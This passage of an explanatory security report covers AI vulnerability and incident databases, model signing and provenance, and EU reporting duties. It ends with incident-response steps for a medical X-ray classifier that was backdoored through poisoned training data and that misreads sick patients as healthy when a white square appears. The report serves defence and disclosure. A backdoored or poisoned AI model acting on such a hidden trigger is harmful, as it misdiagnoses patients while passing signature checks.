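The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, comes closer to a CVE list for models. Contributors submit individual problems, and each gets its own number. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities there, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. According to the paper, AVID covers the development of models but not their deployment or operation. The July 2026 table has more than 1,500 entries for AVID. The larger figure probably includes reports, which AVID lists separately from vulnerabilities. One vulnerability can have several reports.

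In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) propose a new database with 15 fields for each flaw, including the model's details, the root cause and a severity score designed for AI. They say AI has no equivalent of CWE, but this overlooks CWE-1039.

Their sample record shows how hard the scoring would be. It describes membership inference, in which an attacker works out from a model's answers whether a particular item was in its training data. They score this 9.0 out of 10, although the training data in the example consists of handwritten digits, and learning that somebody's "7" was among them harms nobody. If the model were trained on lung cancer cases, the same attack could reveal a patient's diagnosis by showing that their X-ray was in the training set. A single score for the attack hides that difference,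 as it did when Spring and colleagues scored gradient descent.

Incident databases start with reports of harm. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,500 entries and the OECD's monitor has more than 16,600, mostly drawn from news reports. Journalists can report that a patient was wrongly sent home, but they rarely have access to the model's weights. MITRE runs a scheme for organisations to share incidents confidentially. This could bring in more technical detail, but outsiders won't see most of it.

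| Source | What it offers | What the clinic would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques and case studies | A list of affected models |
| CWE | General types of error | A list of affected products |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Definitions of attacks and defences | Individual cases |
| AVID | Numbered flaws in AI systems | Coverage of problems that arise in use |
| Public incident databases | Harm that reached the news | The technical cause, in most cases |
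| Confidential incident sharing | Details from affected organisations | Access, unless it takes part |
| Suppliers' bug bounties | A route to the people who can repair the product | Public notice of what others have reported |

Incident databases also mix attacks with accidents. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's website, gives the example of a British traffic camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, so an unrelated driver got a fine. This was an accident, whereas a security incident involves an attacker. The article warns that the OECD's common framework for incident reports contains too little about cybersecurity for security teams to adopt it.

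Standards bodies are building on that framework anyway. According to NIST, a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, lists 36 items of information for each AI incident, and the largest group describes the harm. The European standards body ETSI published its own scheme in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets up a shared directory, with no central owner, through which organisations can find each other's incident databases. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines the incident record, with fields for links to the model and its training data, the steps to reproduce the problem and the action taken. Most of the fields are optional. ETSI plans a third part for security details, but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. ETSI has also chosen Bieringer and colleagues'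 form as the basis for a security standard.

These schemes have a gap for backdoors found before they cause harm. ETSI follows the OECD in defining an incident as an event that leads to harm, such as injury or damage to property. If the clinic discovers the white-square trigger before any patient is misdiagnosed, it has only a "hazard", something that could plausibly lead to an incident. A database limited to incidents would exclude the clinic's report when it could do the most good.

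### Signatures, provenance and lists of components

Other measures, such as model signing, are meant to keep tampered models out. The developer computes a checksum for each of the model's files and signs the list of checksums with a private key, a secret number that only the developer should have. A user recomputes the checksums, compares them with the list, and verifies the signature with the matching public key. If the checksums match and the signature is valid, the files are the ones that the holder of the private key signed.

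Checking a model's signature can reveal that an intruder has replaced version 1.1 of a classifier on a download site. A signature protects better than a checksum alone, because an intruder who can change the file can usually change the checksum published beside it, but can't forge a signature without the signing key.

However, a signature doesn't show how the weights got their values. The supplier whose training data contained ten poisoned X-rays would sign the model with *w* = −2.5 in good faith, and every clinic's check would succeed. A signature also doesn't show that the signer is honest. The person who put the backdoor in XZ Utils had become one of its maintainers and signed the tampered releases. Like any check on files, a signature check also can't detect a weight flipped in memory.

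Signing the training data as well would help only if somebody signed it before the tampering. In the FilmShelf case, a list signed in January would expose ten images added in March. If the supplier signed the collection in April, the signature would cover the poisoned images too and would expose only later changes.

Data provenance is a record of where each example came from, who added or altered it, and when. ETSI quotes a baseline requirement that developers keep an audit trail for an AI system's models, datasets and prompts. At the supplier, such a trail would show that a read-only account had added ten images, which is suspicious in itself. It would help less if a radiologist with permission to add images had mislabelled them on purpose, because every entry would look normal. For text from the web, the trail may lead only to a page that anyone could edit.

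A bill of materials lists a product's components, and many software makers already supply one. Fazelnia and colleagues' version for AI adds the model's architecture, the source of its data, how people collected and labelled that data, and any other model it builds on. From this last item, the owner of the Swedish sign detector would have learned that it came from the backdoored American one. The list has to be complete to be useful, and it identifies components without testing them. Fazelnia and colleagues' sample entry for data quality includes only normalising the images and making the training and test sets similar. Neither step would have removed a white square.

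### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to build and maintain high-risk AI systems that withstand attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, the systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components (which the Act calls model poisoning) and evasion attacks. Article 15 doesn't require the supplier to tell anyone about a poisoned model.

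These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2027 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. An amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley says took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded AI. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group, so the supplier of the clinic's classifier probably has until August 2028.

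Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health, within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For AI medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so the provider would report a patient's injury under the separate rules for medical devices. The rules that define high-risk systems are among those postponed, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before the new dates.

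Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The Act's general requirements apply from December 2027. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the timetable. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that the website for submitting these reports was working.

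| | AI Act, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 73 | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Manufacturers, and to some extent organisations that support open-source software |
| Duty | Resist attacks, including poisoning | Report serious incidents | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
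| Time limit | None, as the duty is continuous | 15 days, or less in grave cases | 24 hours for the first warning |
| In effect from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | In practice, probably the same dates | 11 September 2026 |

These notifications go to national response teams and to ENISA through a platform with measures to protect confidentiality. The clinic couldn't look them up as it can a CVE record, although *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) describes them as public reports. The Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users.

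A vulnerability can be reportable under the Cyber Resilience Act without having a CVE identifier. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and "susceptibility" fits a learned backdoor fairly well. If someone is using a backdoor trigger against a commercial security camera, its maker would struggle to argue that it had nothing to report, even if a CNA had refused to assign an identifier for the model.

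Poisoned data that nobody has exploited yet may count as a severe incident instead. Brombach explains that problems inside a company's development systems matter under the Act if they could compromise products in use, which is how poisoning works.

Neither reporting duty fits the clinic's case well. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, and it generally doesn't cover volunteers who share a free model without a commercial purpose. If FilmShelf isn't itself a medical device, its maker would have to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that a contractor had exploited the missing check. But that warning would be about the image store, not the models trained on its images.

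### After finding a loading flaw or a poisoned model

Suppose the clinic learns of two problems. Its image viewer turns off PyTorch's restrictions without notifying the user, so a malicious model file could run code. A radiologist has also noticed that classifier 2.0 labels sick patients as healthy when the X-ray has a white square in the corner.

| Step | Loading flaw in the viewer | Backdoor in the classifier |
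|---|---|---|
| Confirm it | Compare the installed version with the CVE record | Run the same X-rays with and without the square on a clean machine |
| Limit the harm | Load no new model files | Return diagnosis to the radiologists |
| Keep evidence | Save suspicious files and the computer's logs | Save the exact model files, the settings and the test images |
| Look for past damage | Check whether any file has already run code | Re-read earlier X-rays that the trigger could have affected |
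| Tell others | The viewer's maker, if it doesn't already know | The classifier's developer, the site that hosts it and other users |
| Repair | Install the corrected viewer | Install a retrained classifier |
| Check the repair | Confirm the new version number | Test the new weights with and without the trigger |

The viewer's maker has identified the affected versions and tested a fix, and the clinic's vulnerability scanner can find every computer that needs it. If nobody has loaded a malicious file, the clinic only has to install the fix, which it can finish in an afternoon. If somebody has, the attacker's code may still be on the computer after the fix is installed, so the clinic also has to disconnect the machine, rebuild it and change any passwords stored there.

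The clinic itself has to establish the facts about the classifier. If the backdoor appears on a clean machine and the file's checksum matches the developer's, every other user of version 2.0 has the same backdoor and needs an urgent warning.

The clinic should keep the bad model rather than delete it, because the developer needs it to trace the poisoned images and investigators may need it to establish what happened. After a serious incident, the AI Act will forbid the provider of a high-risk system to alter it in a way that could affect the investigation until the provider has told the authorities. The clinic can stop using the model and keep a copy on a disconnected disk.

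Rechecking the model's past results is usually the largest job, and knowing the trigger makes it much smaller. Suppose the classifier has read 10,000 X-rays and one in 250 has the trigger, a white corner, whether by chance or because someone put it there. A radiologist then has to re-read about 40 images. If the clinic knows that the model has a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger, a radiologist has to re-read every X-ray that the model called healthy.

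The developer has to find the poisoned examples, retrain, and work out which other models used the same data or started from the same weights. With an audit trail and a bill of materials, it can find those examples and models by searching its records. Without them, it may have to warn everyone who downloaded anything from it in that period. It can ask a CNA for a CVE identifier for version 2.0, which the CVE rules permit but don't require, and submit the case to AVID so that it has an identifier others can look up.

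Before accepting version 2.1, the clinic should run the saved test images through it with and without the square, because a valid signature and a higher version number don't show that the backdoor is gone. It should also try squares of other sizes and in other corners, since a repair can leave a slightly different trigger working. It should mark version 2.0 as unsafe in its backups so that a technician restoring the server doesn't reinstall the backdoor.
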